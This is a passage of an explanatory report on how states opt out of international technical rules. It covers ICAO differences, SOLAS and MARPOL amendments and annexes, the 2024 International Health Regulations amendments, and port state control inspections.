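A difference can also be very narrow. Hungary's list, published by the air traffic company HungaroControl (2023), is arranged by annex paragraph. One entry concerns the standard for validating pilot licences issued by other states. Hungary recognises licences from other EU countries without issuing a separate authorisation, so it departs from that paragraph but can still apply the rest of the licensing annex.

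Hungary puts this difference in ICAO's category B, which covers rules that differ in character or achieve the same end by other means. Category A covers rules stricter than the standard, and category C covers rules that are less protective or that the state has not fully put in place. A long list of differences therefore does not necessarily indicate poor safety.

States also have no final deadline for filing a difference. A state that complied with a standard in 2018 can change its law in 2026 and file a difference then. A SOLAS party that did not object to an amendment in 2018, by contrast, has to comply with it, persuade the other parties to change it, or leave the treaty.

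A state can vary ICAO's rules of the air in its own airspace but not over the high seas, where Article 12 applies them without exceptions. Article 38 does not cover ICAO's recommended practices, which states may ignore without notice, although the Assembly has urged them to report those departures too.

Lawyers disagree about how binding this leaves the standards. Thaker writes of their "conditional binding force", while the EU paper treats them as legally binding once in force. The disagreement matters most when a state departs from a standard without telling anyone. That state has at least broken its duty to notify, and a foreign pilot arriving there may expect a procedure that local controllers do not use.

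### One standard, from adoption to application

In 2018 the Council adopted standards for CORSIA, a scheme under which airlines offset part of the growth in carbon emissions from international flights. The standards formed a new volume of Annex 16, which covers environmental protection.

| Date | Step | Days after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2018 | Council adopts the standards | 0 |
| 22 October 2018 | Time for disapproval ends and the standards become effective | 117 |
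| 1 December 2018 | ICAO's requested date for notices of differences | 157 |
| 1 January 2019 | Standards become applicable | 188 |

States can no longer block a standard from its effective date, and from its applicability date they must apply it or have a difference on file. Airlines covered by the scheme therefore had to monitor their emissions from 1 January 2019.

The process took just over six months, about a third of the minimum time for a SOLAS amendment. ICAO also gave states until December to report differences, far longer than the 60 days allowed in Article 38.

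EU countries already had an emissions trading law that covered some of the same flights and conflicted with parts of CORSIA. In November 2018 the EU agreed that its members would file differences where their law departed from the new volume, rather than try to defeat the standards. The EU now has a standing procedure for agreeing its positions on ICAO standards and on notices of differences, covered in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision establishing the criteria and the procedure for establishing the position* (2025).

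### How many differences go unreported

According to ICAO, 188 states had notified differences through its online system by 2024, so almost every member has used the system at least once. The figure does not show how many differences they filed or left out.

Unreported differences have been common. More than 70 per cent of states had no effective system for identifying and notifying differences, according to audit results cited in GlobalSpec's catalogue entry for an ICAO manual on the subject. The figure is some years old and measures states' procedures, not the share of differences that went unreported. But a government that never compares its laws with the annexes cannot know what to report, so an empty entry may mean either that the state fully complies or that it never checked.

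Filing differences takes considerable paperwork, because a state has to compare thousands of provisions with its own rules and repeat the work whenever either changes. A paper for ICAO's 2013 Assembly called for an easier online system that worked in all the official languages, and noted that ICAO was still telling states in its letters to use a paper form. The European Civil Aviation Conference's *Member States share EFOD experience to strengthen implementation* (2025) describes a workshop where 15 European states discussed how to track standards across the many agencies that apply them. Most of these governments are well staffed, so states elsewhere probably find the work harder.

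### Audits and restrictions on foreign airlines

ICAO has audited its members' safety oversight since the 1990s. It checks whether each government has the laws, inspectors and procedures to apply the standards, and gives each state a score. The world average has been around 70 per cent in recent years. According to ICAO's *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024), a set of training slides, states fill in one checklist for both the audit programme and reporting differences under Article 38. This saves work but may discourage candour, since a government that reports a less protective rule is giving evidence to its auditors.

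ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other states can restrict its flights. Article 33 gives them grounds to do so, because they must recognise a foreign aircraft's or pilot's certificate only if the requirements behind it meet ICAO's minimum standards. A state that files a category C difference notifies the others that its requirements may not meet those standards.

The United States assesses the government that oversees an airline rather than the airline. If that government falls short of ICAO standards, the Federal Aviation Administration puts the country in Category 2, which means its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. The European Union publishes a list of banned carriers, which can cover a single airline or every airline certified by one state.

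In Thailand's case, an audit led to such restrictions. ICAO audited the country in January 2015 and found serious weaknesses in how it certified airlines. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and in June ICAO published a "significant safety concern". The United States moved Thailand to Category 2 that December. The EU looked at the same problems but banned no Thai airline. Thailand recertified its carriers, and ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017, but the American downgrade lasted until 2025.

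Thailand's main trouble was weak supervision, not a rule at odds with the annexes, so filing differences would not have protected it. Foreign regulators decide what they will accept, so the loose opt-out in Article 38 gives less freedom in practice to a country whose airlines fly abroad. Opting out has much milder consequences for a state that has few international carriers or is large enough to set terms for others.

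### Rejection and reservation in the health regulations

The International Health Regulations set out how states detect, report and respond to diseases that may spread across borders. The World Health Assembly, where all members of the World Health Organization (WHO) are represented, can adopt them by simple majority, although governments usually seek consensus. Under Article 22 of the WHO Constitution, such regulations bind every member except those that notify the Director-General of a rejection or reservation in time.

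Article 59 of the Regulations gives states ten months from the Director-General's notification to reject an amendment or make a reservation, and later notices have no effect. The amendment enters into force two months after that period ends.

A state that rejects an amendment under Article 61 is not bound by it. The state need not give reasons and can withdraw the rejection at any time. A reservation under Article 62 excludes or changes only part of the amendment, and other states have three months to object to it. If at least a third of the parties object, the Director-General asks the state to consider withdrawing the reservation. If the state refuses, the matter goes to the Health Assembly, which can find by majority vote that the reservation is incompatible with the purpose of the Regulations. If the Assembly finds this, the amendment does not enter into force for that state until the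 state withdraws the reservation.

Other governments can challenge a state's reservation to one paragraph of an amendment, but not its rejection of the whole amendment. This protects the text from piecemeal changes, but it also gives a government that expects a challenge to its reservation a reason to reject the whole amendment.

Under Article 59(3), governments that accept an amendment but cannot change their laws in time can also declare which adjustments are outstanding and take up to 12 months more to finish them. The amendment binds them in the meantime.

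### The 2024 amendments

The United States started the latest round of changes in January 2022 by proposing a broad package of amendments after the COVID-19 pandemic. That May, the Assembly agreed only to shorten the timetable for future amendments, cutting the period for rejection from 18 months to 10 and the wait before entry into force from 24 months to 12.

Over the next two years, governments negotiated more than 300 proposals, and on 1 June 2024 the Assembly adopted a much smaller set by consensus. The amendments created a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", required each state to designate a national authority for the Regulations, and added provisions on access to health products and on finance. The Director-General notified states on 19 September 2024, so the period for rejection ended on 19 July 2025 and the amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025.

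| Response by the deadline | States |
|---|---|
| Rejected, pending approval at home | Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Germany, Netherlands, Philippines |
| Rejected without citing a need for such approval | Argentina, Israel, Italy, United States |
| Accepted with a reservation | Holy See, Switzerland |
| Sought extra time to adjust national law | Croatia, Cyprus, France, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta, South Africa |

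Eleven of the 196 parties rejected the amendments, seven of them because they had not finished their domestic procedures. Brazil and Canada said in their notices that they supported the changes, and Germany said it "greatly regrets" having to reject them. Under the old 18-month period, these governments would have had until March 2026. The shorter timetable brought the amendments into force sooner, but it probably also increased the number of states not bound by them.

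Five of the 11 are EU members. An EU decision had invited member states to accept the amendments without reservations where they concerned matters under common EU rules. France and Germany both needed more time, but France could let itself be bound and adjust its laws later, while Germany's constitution required the legislation first.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave the government's reasons in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025). It said that the amendments were vaguely worded, would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions, and could allow censorship, and that the Assembly had rushed them through.

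The claim about lockdowns is wrong. The Regulations define the WHO's temporary recommendations as non-binding advice, and the amendments did not change that. The concern about speech has more basis, because the amendments require each state to develop the capacity to deal with misinformation. Switzerland had a similar concern and entered a reservation on that point alone, citing freedom of expression. As for haste, governments were still settling the text during the Assembly, although the Regulations require proposals to reach states four months beforehand. Defenders can reply that governments had been negotiating for two years.

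The other three governments explained less. Argentina referred to a review of legal, institutional and budgetary implications, Israel referred to "current circumstances", and Italy gave no reason in its letter.

Australia neither rejected the amendments nor made a reservation, although its parliament had not finished examining them. The parliament's treaties committee had begun an inquiry, but the inquiry lapsed before an election. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, the committee received the amendments again on 29 July 2025, ten days after the deadline for rejecting them, and held its public hearing on 23 October, when they had been in force for a month. It received 307 submissions, including four campaigns with more than 14,000 contributions between them.

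### The position in late 2026

In their presentation *Update from the World Health Organization*, WHO officials Shideed and Barragán Montes counted 184 of 197 parties as bound by the amended Regulations. Palestine had joined in December 2025, and Germany was no longer among the states outside. Canada has since withdrawn its rejection too.

Four of the remaining states, Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia, had rejected the shorter timetable in 2023 and so kept the old one. They had until 19 March 2026 to decide on the 2024 amendments, which would bind them from 19 September 2026 unless they rejected them. The Netherlands rejected them early, pending parliamentary approval. New Zealand also rejected them. The country's College of Public Health Medicine criticised that decision as against the national interest in *NZ's Rejection Of Amendments To WHO's International Health Regulations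 Ill-Advised*, published by Scoop.

The political rejections seem more likely to last than the procedural ones. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness with 153 states in favour. Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026) names the three opponents as the United States, Israel and Argentina, which had all rejected the 2024 amendments.

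The Pandemic Agreement, which governments negotiated alongside the amendments, illustrates the delay that the opt-out procedure avoided. The Assembly adopted it in May 2025 under Article 19 of the WHO Constitution, and it requires ratification (South Centre, 2025). States cannot even sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting vaccines and treatments. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target for that annex. The Agreement is more ambitious than the amendments, so procedure explains only part of the delay.

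### The three procedures compared

| | IMO (SOLAS and MARPOL annexes) | ICAO annexes | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts | Two thirds of parties voting in the committee | Two thirds of the 36-member Council | The World Health Assembly |
| What silence means | Acceptance of the amendment | No disapproval, and a duty to comply or report a difference | Acceptance of the amendment |
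| Partial opt-out | No express provision | Yes, down to a single paragraph | Yes, by a reservation that other states can challenge |
| Deadline | SOLAS: usually two years, at least one; MARPOL: at least ten months | At least three months to disapprove; 60 days to report a difference after an amendment, but later departures are possible | Ten months from notification |
| Consequence of refusal for the state | Amendment does not bind it, but foreign ports may not accept its ships' certificates | Its own rule applies, but other states may refuse certificates below the standard | Previous text still applies, with no set penalty |
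| What blocks the change for everyone | About a third of parties, or half of world tonnage | A majority of member states | Nothing after adoption |

The procedures differ most when many states refuse. A SOLAS amendment would fail if 45 per cent of the parties objected. An ICAO standard would still take effect if 45 per cent of states disapproved, and those states could then file differences. If 55 per cent refused, the ICAO standard would fail as well, but a health amendment would enter into force for the remaining 45 per cent.

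## Which version of the rules binds which state

A treaty is fragmented when its parties owe different duties because they joined different parts of it or refused different amendments. The health regulations are now fragmented, since most states follow the 2024 text and about a dozen still follow an older one. At the IMO, a state can end up with its own version of a treaty by declining an optional annex, not joining a later protocol, or objecting to an amendment.

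### MARPOL's six annexes

Every state that joins MARPOL must accept Annex I, on oil, and Annex II, on harmful liquids carried in bulk. Annexes III (harmful substances in packages), IV (sewage) and V (garbage) are optional, but a state that does not want them must exclude them when it joins. A 1997 protocol added Annex VI, on air pollution, which binds only the MARPOL parties that also join the protocol.

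MARPOL entered into force in October 1983, but its 1978 protocol postponed Annex II for at least three years, and the annex took effect only in April 1987. Under the text in i-law's *Protocol of 1978 Relating to the International Convention*, the parties had no obligations and could claim no privileges under Annex II until then.

The United States and Liberia both ratified in 1980 without excluding the optional annexes, and so accepted them by default. In July 1983 they asked the IMO to correct this, and the United States blamed a clerical error. The Secretary-General proposed to make the corrections unless a party objected. No party objected, so both states were released from the annexes. France said that the decision should not set a precedent.

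Many other early members, including China, India, Britain and the Soviet Union, excluded all three optional annexes. Annex V entered into force at the end of 1988, Annex III in 1992 and Annex IV in September 2003, almost 30 years after its adoption. By August 2021 most MARPOL parties had accepted all three, according to IMO's *Status of Treaties* (2021).

| Part of MARPOL | Parties, August 2021 | Share of world tonnage | MARPOL parties outside it | Their share of world tonnage |
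|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annexes I and II | 160 | 98.86% | None | None |
| Annex III | 150 | 98.33% | 10 | 0.53% |
| Annex IV | 146 | 96.32% | 14 | 2.54% |
| Annex V | 155 | 98.49% | 5 | 0.37% |
| Annex VI | 100 | 96.65% | 60 | 2.21% |

Three eighths of MARPOL's parties were outside Annex VI, but those 60 states had on average less than 0.04 per cent of the world's tonnage each. Annex VI now has 114 parties, counting Qatar and the 113 in the Dutch Treaty Database. ENGINE puts their share of world tonnage at more than 97 per cent. In January 2018, IMO's *Status of Treaties* (2018) listed 89 parties with 96.18 per cent. Twenty-five more states have joined since then, but the parties' share has risen by only about one percentage point.

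The 2021 figures also show that between 71 and 100 of the 160 parties (44 to 63 per cent) had accepted all six annexes. The last four rows of the table contain 89 missing acceptances. The lower figure assumes that each belonged to a different state, and the higher that they overlapped as much as possible. By the same calculation, the fleets of the parties that had accepted all six made up between 93 and 96 per cent of world tonnage.

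The way a state joins each annex may explain part of the pattern. More than 90 per cent of MARPOL parties had accepted each of the annexes that bound them unless they opted out, compared with 63 per cent for Annex VI, which they had to opt into. This fits Galbraith's finding about defaults. But Annex VI is also much newer, and its limits on sulphur in fuel are expensive to meet. Shipowners themselves want more governments to join. *Promoting Maritime Treaty Ratification* (2025), from the International Chamber of Shipping's joint campaign with the CMI, lists the 1997 protocol among the treaties that need wider ratification.

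### Objections and disputed declarations

Objections create much smaller gaps, because each one concerns a single amendment and few governments object. i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974, as Amended* lists nearly 60 sets of SOLAS amendments adopted between 1981 and 2018. Its notes record one objection, by Britain in December 1993, and two delays, for Egypt and Panama. The notes may be incomplete, but even several times as many objections would leave the parties' duties almost identical.

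A government can also opt out of many amendments at once. In 1986 Colombia told the IMO that MARPOL amendments would need its express approval. It said it already struggled to meet the cost of the original requirements and would be even less able to comply with stricter ones.

Governments sometimes disagree about whether a state has opted out of a rule. When France joined MARPOL, it declared that a rule in Annex I, which is compulsory, on oil discharges in the Mediterranean could apply to tankers there only if they were heading for a port equipped to receive oily waste. Sweden treated the declaration as a forbidden reservation and refused to accept it, and Italy also objected. Norway took note of it as a statement without the legal effect of a reservation, so in Norway's view France had the same duties as the other parties.

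### A worked example

Only the rules that both have accepted apply between two parties. If one has accepted an amendment and the other has objected, the earlier text applies.

Suppose A and B are flag states and P is a port state. All three have joined MARPOL, and the IMO then tightens a limit in Annex VI.

| State | Annexes I and II | Annex IV (sewage) | Annex VI (air pollution) | New limit in Annex VI |
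|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Objected |
| B | Accepted | Excluded | Accepted | Accepted by silence |
| P | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted by silence |

Each pair of states then has a different set of mutual duties.

| Pair | Oil and bulk liquids | Sewage | Air pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Annexes I and II | None | Old limit |
| A and P | Annexes I and II | Annex IV | Old limit |
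| B and P | Annexes I and II | None | New limit |

A must make its ships follow the sewage rules, and P must ensure that its ports can receive their sewage. B has no obligation to P on sewage and no right under MARPOL to use those facilities. B must hold its ships to the new air pollution limit, while A may keep to the old one.

The duties are simpler in practice than the table suggests, because a flag state must prohibit violations by its ships wherever they occur. B therefore has to apply the new limit even when its ships visit A. B owes that duty to P, but A also gets cleaner air. A's ships can still pollute up to the old limit and may be cheaper to run, unless P imposes the new limit on them in port.

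Under SOLAS, other parties could also refuse to accept the certificates of A's ships on the subject of the amendment. When France joined SOLAS, it rejected the rule that allows this, declaring that no state could invoke it against French ships because it was contrary to international law. If France were the objector, P could argue that SOLAS allowed it to disregard the certificate, and France could reply that it had never accepted that rule.

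MARPOL has four optional annexes, so it has 16 possible versions even before any state objects to an amendment. The UNECE vehicle agreement can have many more, because states accept its regulations one by one.

### States that join later

A state that joins SOLAS after an amendment's deemed acceptance date joins the treaty as amended. MARPOL's 1978 protocol contains the same rule. A new member therefore takes on decades of amendments at once and cannot object to them, even if another state did. An objector that left the treaty and rejoined would lose its exemption.

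This rule can give a new member more duties than an old one. An old member can avoid being bound by an amendment to the articles of SOLAS by never accepting it, but a state that joins after the amendment has received enough acceptances is bound automatically.

The timing is awkward for states that join while an amendment is pending. The next common date for SOLAS amendments is 1 January 2028, which implies a deemed acceptance date of 1 July 2027. A state becomes a party three months after it deposits its accession. On a plain reading of SOLAS, this has the following results.

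| Accession deposited | Becomes a party | Can it object? | Can it exempt itself for a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 June 2027 | Yes, for one month | Yes |
| 1 May 2027 | 1 August 2027 | No | Yes |
| 1 November 2027 | 1 February 2028 | No | No |

A state that deposited its accession in May would do so before the amendment was accepted, but would become a party too late to object. The amendment would still bind it from January, because by then it would be a party that had not objected. A government that disliked the amendment would have to join early enough to object, or accept the amendment as a condition of membership.

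### Can "generally accepted" rules bind a state that refused them?

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which sets out states' basic rights and duties at sea, may close some of these gaps because it often refers to more detailed rules made elsewhere. Article 211 requires each flag state to have laws on pollution from ships that are at least as effective as the "generally accepted international rules and standards" made through the competent international organisation or a diplomatic conference (Centre for International Law, *1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, 2017). Article 94 has a similar requirement for safety.

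Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025) describes these rules as technical and detailed, usually about safety and the environment. This fits the annexes of SOLAS and MARPOL. IMO also discussed international organisations as forums for developing such rules in a written statement to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

On a broad reading, UNCLOS parties must follow such rules whether or not they have joined the treaty that contains them. The US National Academies took this view in suggesting that UNCLOS parties may be expected to comply with MARPOL's garbage rules, in Annex V, even if they never accepted them. Pakistan and Thailand have joined UNCLOS but not MARPOL's Annex VI. If the broad reading is right and Annex VI is generally accepted, they must hold their ships to its limit of 0.5 per cent sulphur in fuel. UNCLOS also has compulsory dispute settlement, so another party might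 be able to sue them. The argument does not apply to Venezuela, which has joined neither UNCLOS nor Annex VI.

On a narrower reading, a state has to follow only the detailed rules it has accepted under the treaty containing them. Otherwise the right to object to a MARPOL amendment would give an UNCLOS party little protection. Governments negotiated UNCLOS between 1973 and 1982, when MARPOL's optional annexes and objection procedure had already been published. They would probably have used plainer words if they had meant to override them.

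Supporters of the broad reading can answer that the state consented when it joined UNCLOS. An objection frees it from the duty under MARPOL, but UNCLOS is a separate promise. Silence can bind a party under a tacit acceptance clause for a similar reason, but that clause expressly allows a state to refuse.

In 2016 the arbitral tribunal in the South China Sea dispute between the Philippines and China adopted part of the broad reading. It held that Article 94 of UNCLOS incorporates the international rules on preventing collisions, so China had breached UNCLOS by breaking them. But China was already a party to the collision treaty, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether UNCLOS could impose a rule that a state had refused.

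Some IMO rules may also bind states through customary law, which does not depend on a treaty. According to *The "Other" Law of the Sea*, countries follow many IMO rules so widely that the rules have arguably become custom, binding even on states outside the treaties "if they have not expressly 'opted out.'" But an objection is an express opt-out, so this argument does not cover states that have objected to an amendment, which are the most important case here.

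It is also unclear how widely a rule must be accepted to count as generally accepted. The parties to Annex VI account for nearly all of the world's tonnage but only about three fifths of its states. An amendment can enter into force even if 37 of the 114 parties object, and it would then be hard to call it generally accepted. If only one state objects, the rule clearly has wide support, even though that state has clearly refused it.

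The broad reading is most persuasive when the rule is long established and the state never joined the annex. It is much weaker when the state objected in time. Even where it applies, the state has duties under UNCLOS without the vote or the recognised certificates that come with joining MARPOL.

### Which source does most

Separate protocols fragment IMO rules more than optional annexes or objections do. In August 2021, Annex VI, which was added by a separate protocol, accounted for 60 of the 89 gaps within MARPOL. The optional annexes left slightly more tonnage uncovered than Annex VI, mostly because of Annex IV, which the United States has not joined. But other IMO treaties and their protocols showed larger differences that month.

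| Subject | Original treaty | Later protocol |
|---|---|---|
| How deeply ships may be loaded | 1966: 164 parties, 98.9% of tonnage | 1988: 118 parties, 97.7% |
| Action at sea against pollution after accidents | 1969: 90 parties, 76.0% | 1973: 58 parties, 56.4% |
| Dumping waste at sea | 1972: 87 parties, 57.7% | 1996: 53 parties, 40.5% |
| Limits on shipowners' liability | 1976: 55 parties, 51.9% | 1996: 63 parties, 69.1% |

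Tonnage is a poor guide to some of these gaps. When a ship damages a harbour, for example, the limit on the owner's liability depends mainly on which treaty binds the state where the claim goes to court, and that state may have hardly any ships.

The protocol on loading introduced tacit acceptance for a treaty whose earlier amendments had stalled. The faster procedure applied only to states that ratified the protocol, and 46 fewer states had done so than had joined the original treaty. A state that does nothing is not bound by a protocol, but it is bound by a tacitly accepted amendment unless it sends a notice opting out.

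## Port inspections of ships from states that stayed out

When a ship whose flag state has refused a rule enters a foreign port, it comes under the authority of the port's government, which may have accepted the rule. Many shipping treaties therefore let governments inspect foreign ships in their ports and, if necessary, stop them from leaving. This practice is called port state control. IMO's *Port State Control* calls these inspections a "second line of defence" because the flag state keeps the main responsibility for its ships.

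### What inspectors do on board

An inspector starts with the ship's certificates, in which the flag state confirms that the ship meets a treaty's requirements. Under Article 5 of MARPOL, reproduced in acts.co.za's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* (1986), each party must normally give another party's certificate the same validity as its own. According to IMO, the inspector should go beyond the documents only if there are "clear grounds" to believe that the ship's condition does not match them, or that the master or crew do not know essential procedures.

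Inspectors also look around the ship. The British guidance note *MGN 711 (M) The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2026* includes the bridge, engine room, galley and steering gear in even the most basic inspection. High-risk ships get an expanded inspection, as do tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years old. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *IMO Procedures for Port State Control 2025* (2026) warns owners that the latest IMO procedures are much less tolerant of "paper compliance".

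Inspectors record each fault as a deficiency. The crew can often correct a minor one on the spot or by an agreed date. If a deficiency is serious, the inspector detains the ship, which may not sail until it can do so without endangering the people on board or the marine environment. The Paris MoU's *Guidelines on detention and action taken* (2026), written for inspectors in Europe and the North Atlantic, leave the decision to detain to the inspector's professional judgement, so two inspectors may treat the same ship differently.

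The port releases the ship once the crew or a yard has made the repairs. If the port has no suitable yard, the ship may sail to the nearest port that has one. Between 2023 and 2025 the Paris MoU banned ships from its members' ports 45 times. Eleven of these bans were for failing to call at the agreed repair yard, 33 followed repeated detentions, and one was for sailing while under detention.

### Regional agreements and how they choose ships

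Inspecting every ship at every port would waste time, so neighbouring governments share their results through nine regional agreements, most of them called memoranda of understanding (MoUs). The Paris MoU covers Europe and the North Atlantic, and the Tokyo MOU covers Asia and the Pacific. The other seven cover Latin America, the Caribbean, West and Central Africa, the Black Sea, the Mediterranean, the Indian Ocean and the Persian Gulf. The United States Coast Guard runs its own system.

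The figures below come from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

| | Paris MoU | Tokyo MOU |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections in 2025 | 16,474 | 35,546 |
| Inspections that found a deficiency | 9,879 (60%) | 23,230 (65%) |
| Detentions | 688 | 1,255 |
| Detentions as a share of inspections | 4.18% | 3.53% |
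| The same share in 2019 | 2.99% | 3.13% |

Both agreements give each ship a risk profile, which depends partly on the record of its flag. The Paris MoU puts flags on a white, grey or black list according to their detentions over three years. It treats a detention rate of 7 per cent as the yardstick and allows for chance. If a flag's ships have had *N* inspections, it goes on the black list when its detentions exceed

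0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93).

To be on the white list, a flag must keep its detentions below a lower limit, calculated with the same formula but with both plus signs changed to minus. Cameroon's ships had 138 inspections and 44 detentions between 2023 and 2025, above the black-list limit of 15 detentions for that number of inspections. Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections and 338 detentions, below the white-list limit of 369, even though their detention rate in 2025 was above the regional average.

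A ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list and has undergone an IMO audit. Poorly maintained ships therefore bring closer attention to the rest of their registry, including well-maintained ships. The ten flags now on the black list accounted for about 5 per cent of Paris inspections over the three years but about a fifth of the detentions.

### Ships of states outside the treaty

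Article 5(4) of MARPOL requires parties to apply the convention's requirements to ships from states that have not joined it, as far as necessary to ensure that these ships get "no more favourable treatment" than the parties' own ships. The 1978 protocol to SOLAS, published in Tractatenblad (1978), the Dutch treaty series, contains the same rule.

Thailand, for example, has not joined Annex VI of MARPOL. If a Thai ship calls at Rotterdam, Dutch inspectors should hold it to the annex's limit on sulphur in fuel. The ship has no Annex VI certificate that the Netherlands must accept, so inspectors have more reason to check its fuel than they would for a party's ship.

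The Netherlands is applying its own law to a ship in its own port, and Article 5(4) obliges it to do so without exempting ships from non-parties. This gives the Thai government no new duty under a treaty it never accepted, and Annex VI does not restrict what Thai ships burn if they stay away from the parties' ports.

A port state can normally enforce a rule on foreign ships only if it has accepted the rule itself. Under an earlier version of the Paris memorandum, published on the Latvian legal site Likumi.lv, each authority applies only the treaties its state has joined and the amendments its state has accepted. Staying out of a treaty therefore affects a state's port inspections as well as its own ships. Papua New Guinea, which carried out 175 inspections in 2025, had joined SOLAS by the end of that year but not its 1978 or 1988 protocols. It could still choose to treat non-parties' ships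 strictly, but the 1978 protocol did not oblige it to.

### Ships of a party that objected

SOLAS has a separate rule for states that joined the treaty and then objected to an amendment. Under Article VIII(d)(i), reproduced by i-law, a party that accepted the amendment "shall not be obliged to extend the benefit of the present Convention" to certificates of the objector's ships, but only on matters the amendment covers. If a government objected to a new rule on fire detectors, other parties could disregard its ships' certificates on fire detectors but would have to honour them on lifeboats.

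The provision gives port states a choice, whereas the rule for non-parties imposes a duty. A port state that wants the objector's trade may go on accepting the old certificates. The article removes the protection that a certificate gives, but it does not expressly allow a port state to impose the new standard, so the state has to rely on its own law to demand better fire detectors.

MARPOL may be harsher, because Article 16 treats an objecting state as a non-party for the amendment it declined. On a plain reading, Article 5(4) then applies to that state's ships, and the other parties have to hold them to the amended rule. The objecting government could reply that Article 5(4) concerns only states outside the whole convention, and that Article 16 only confirms that the amendment doesn't bind it. The first reading fits the words better, but the objecting state's shipowners would then gain little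 from the objection.

| Position of the flag state | Ship in a port under SOLAS | Ship in a port under MARPOL |
|---|---|---|
| Never joined | Port state must give no more favourable treatment, if bound by the 1978 protocol | Port state must give no more favourable treatment |
| Joined, then objected to an amendment | Port state may disregard certificates on the amended matter | Port state probably has to apply the amended rule |
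| Took a temporary exemption | Port state must honour the certificates | No such exemption |

In its reservation to the SOLAS provision, France called it "contrary to international law" but gave no further reasons. France may have thought that a state should not suffer for using its right to object under the treaty.

The other parties can fairly reply that they have to honour French safety certificates only because they agreed to in SOLAS, and that they may attach conditions to that agreement. Without such conditions, if France objected to an amendment, its ships would keep the full benefit of their certificates while their competitors paid for the new equipment. The disagreement has had little practical effect, since i-law's list of SOLAS amendments up to 2018 records no objection by France.

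### Port states acting on their own law

A state is sovereign over its ports, which lie in its internal waters, so it can make entry conditional on requirements that no treaty contains. A flag state's objection at the IMO does not affect those requirements. The United States used this power in its Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which phased in double hulls for tankers using American ports. When the parties to MARPOL adopted their own double-hull rules in 1992, the United States opted out by declaring that the rules would need its express approval, and it went on applying its own law to foreign ships.

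Under UNCLOS, a state that sets conditions for entering its ports to prevent pollution must publish them and notify the IMO, and it may not discriminate against the ships of any one state. Long custom also lets ships in distress seek shelter. Trade agreements may impose further limits.

A port state can more easily defend conditions about a ship's construction than conditions about what the ship did far out at sea, because inspectors can see the hull in port. Article 218 of UNCLOS, quoted by IMO, lets a port state prosecute a ship for a discharge outside that state's waters, but only if the discharge broke applicable international rules. A state therefore cannot use the article to enforce a standard it wrote alone.

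The power is also limited to ships that enter the port. A coastal state may not impose its own rules on the design, equipment or crewing of foreign ships that only pass through its territorial sea, unless those rules implement generally accepted international ones. A port whose requirements are too strict may also lose business to a neighbour, which is one reason governments prefer to act together.

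### Does port control make opting out pointless?

If inspectors can hold every ship to a rule, a flag state gains little by refusing it. Inspections are common enough to worry an owner. The Tokyo MOU estimates that 30,046 ships visited its region in 2025, and its members inspected 19,980 of them, or 66 per cent. If every ship had the same chance of inspection each year, about one in nine would go uninspected for two years running and one in 27 for three.

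The registries with the most power to block an amendment also have many of their ships inspected in foreign ports. Ships from Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands accounted for 35 per cent of Paris MoU inspections in 2025. If one of these states objected to a rule that European ports enforced, owners using its flag would have to comply or give up a large part of their trade. They could also move to another flag without waiting for either government to change its position, and the objecting state's registry would lose their fees.

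Inspection is uneven. China carried out 28 per cent of the Tokyo MOU's inspections in 2025. Singapore, one of the world's busiest ports, carried out 528, about a third as many as Peru. This does not prove that Singapore is lenient, because an inspector has less reason to board a ship that a neighbour has just checked. Differences in detention rates are also hard to interpret. IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* gives a detention rate of 9.07 per cent, apparently as a share of ships rather than inspections. Ships in the Black Sea may be in worse condition, or inspectors there may be stricter.

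The number of deficiencies inspectors find also depends on what they look for. In autumn 2025 the Paris and Tokyo regimes ran a joint campaign on ballast water, which ships carry for stability and which can spread invasive species. Over the year, ballast-water deficiencies rose from 965 to 1,591 in the Paris region and roughly tripled in the Tokyo region. Ballast equipment is unlikely to have deteriorated that much in a year. A new amendment could likewise get little attention in years without a campaign, so an owner might ignore it for some time even while calling at strict ports.

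Inspectors in the Tokyo region made 6,930 checks with the campaign's questionnaire and detained 184 ships. They detained 30 of these because of ballast water, which is 0.43 per cent of the checks. Such a low rate can mean that most ships comply, or that inspectors seldom consider a breach serious enough to detain one.

There is less evidence on whether inspections make ships safer. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* claims that a falling casualty rate, and its strong correlation with the detention rate, prove that the regime has worked. This claim is too strong, because newer ships and better crews would reduce both accidents and detentions even if inspections had no effect. The detention rate has also fluctuated, falling from 3.67 per cent in 2015 to 2.31 per cent in 2021, then reaching 4.32 per cent in 2023. A better test would compare the later accidents of similar ships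 that were and were not inspected.

Repeated detentions are a more direct sign of the limits of port inspections. The Tokyo MOU publishes a monthly list of ships that its members have detained at least three times in twelve months, and 52 ships appeared on it in 2025. Their owners evidently thought it worthwhile to keep trading in the region despite the delays.

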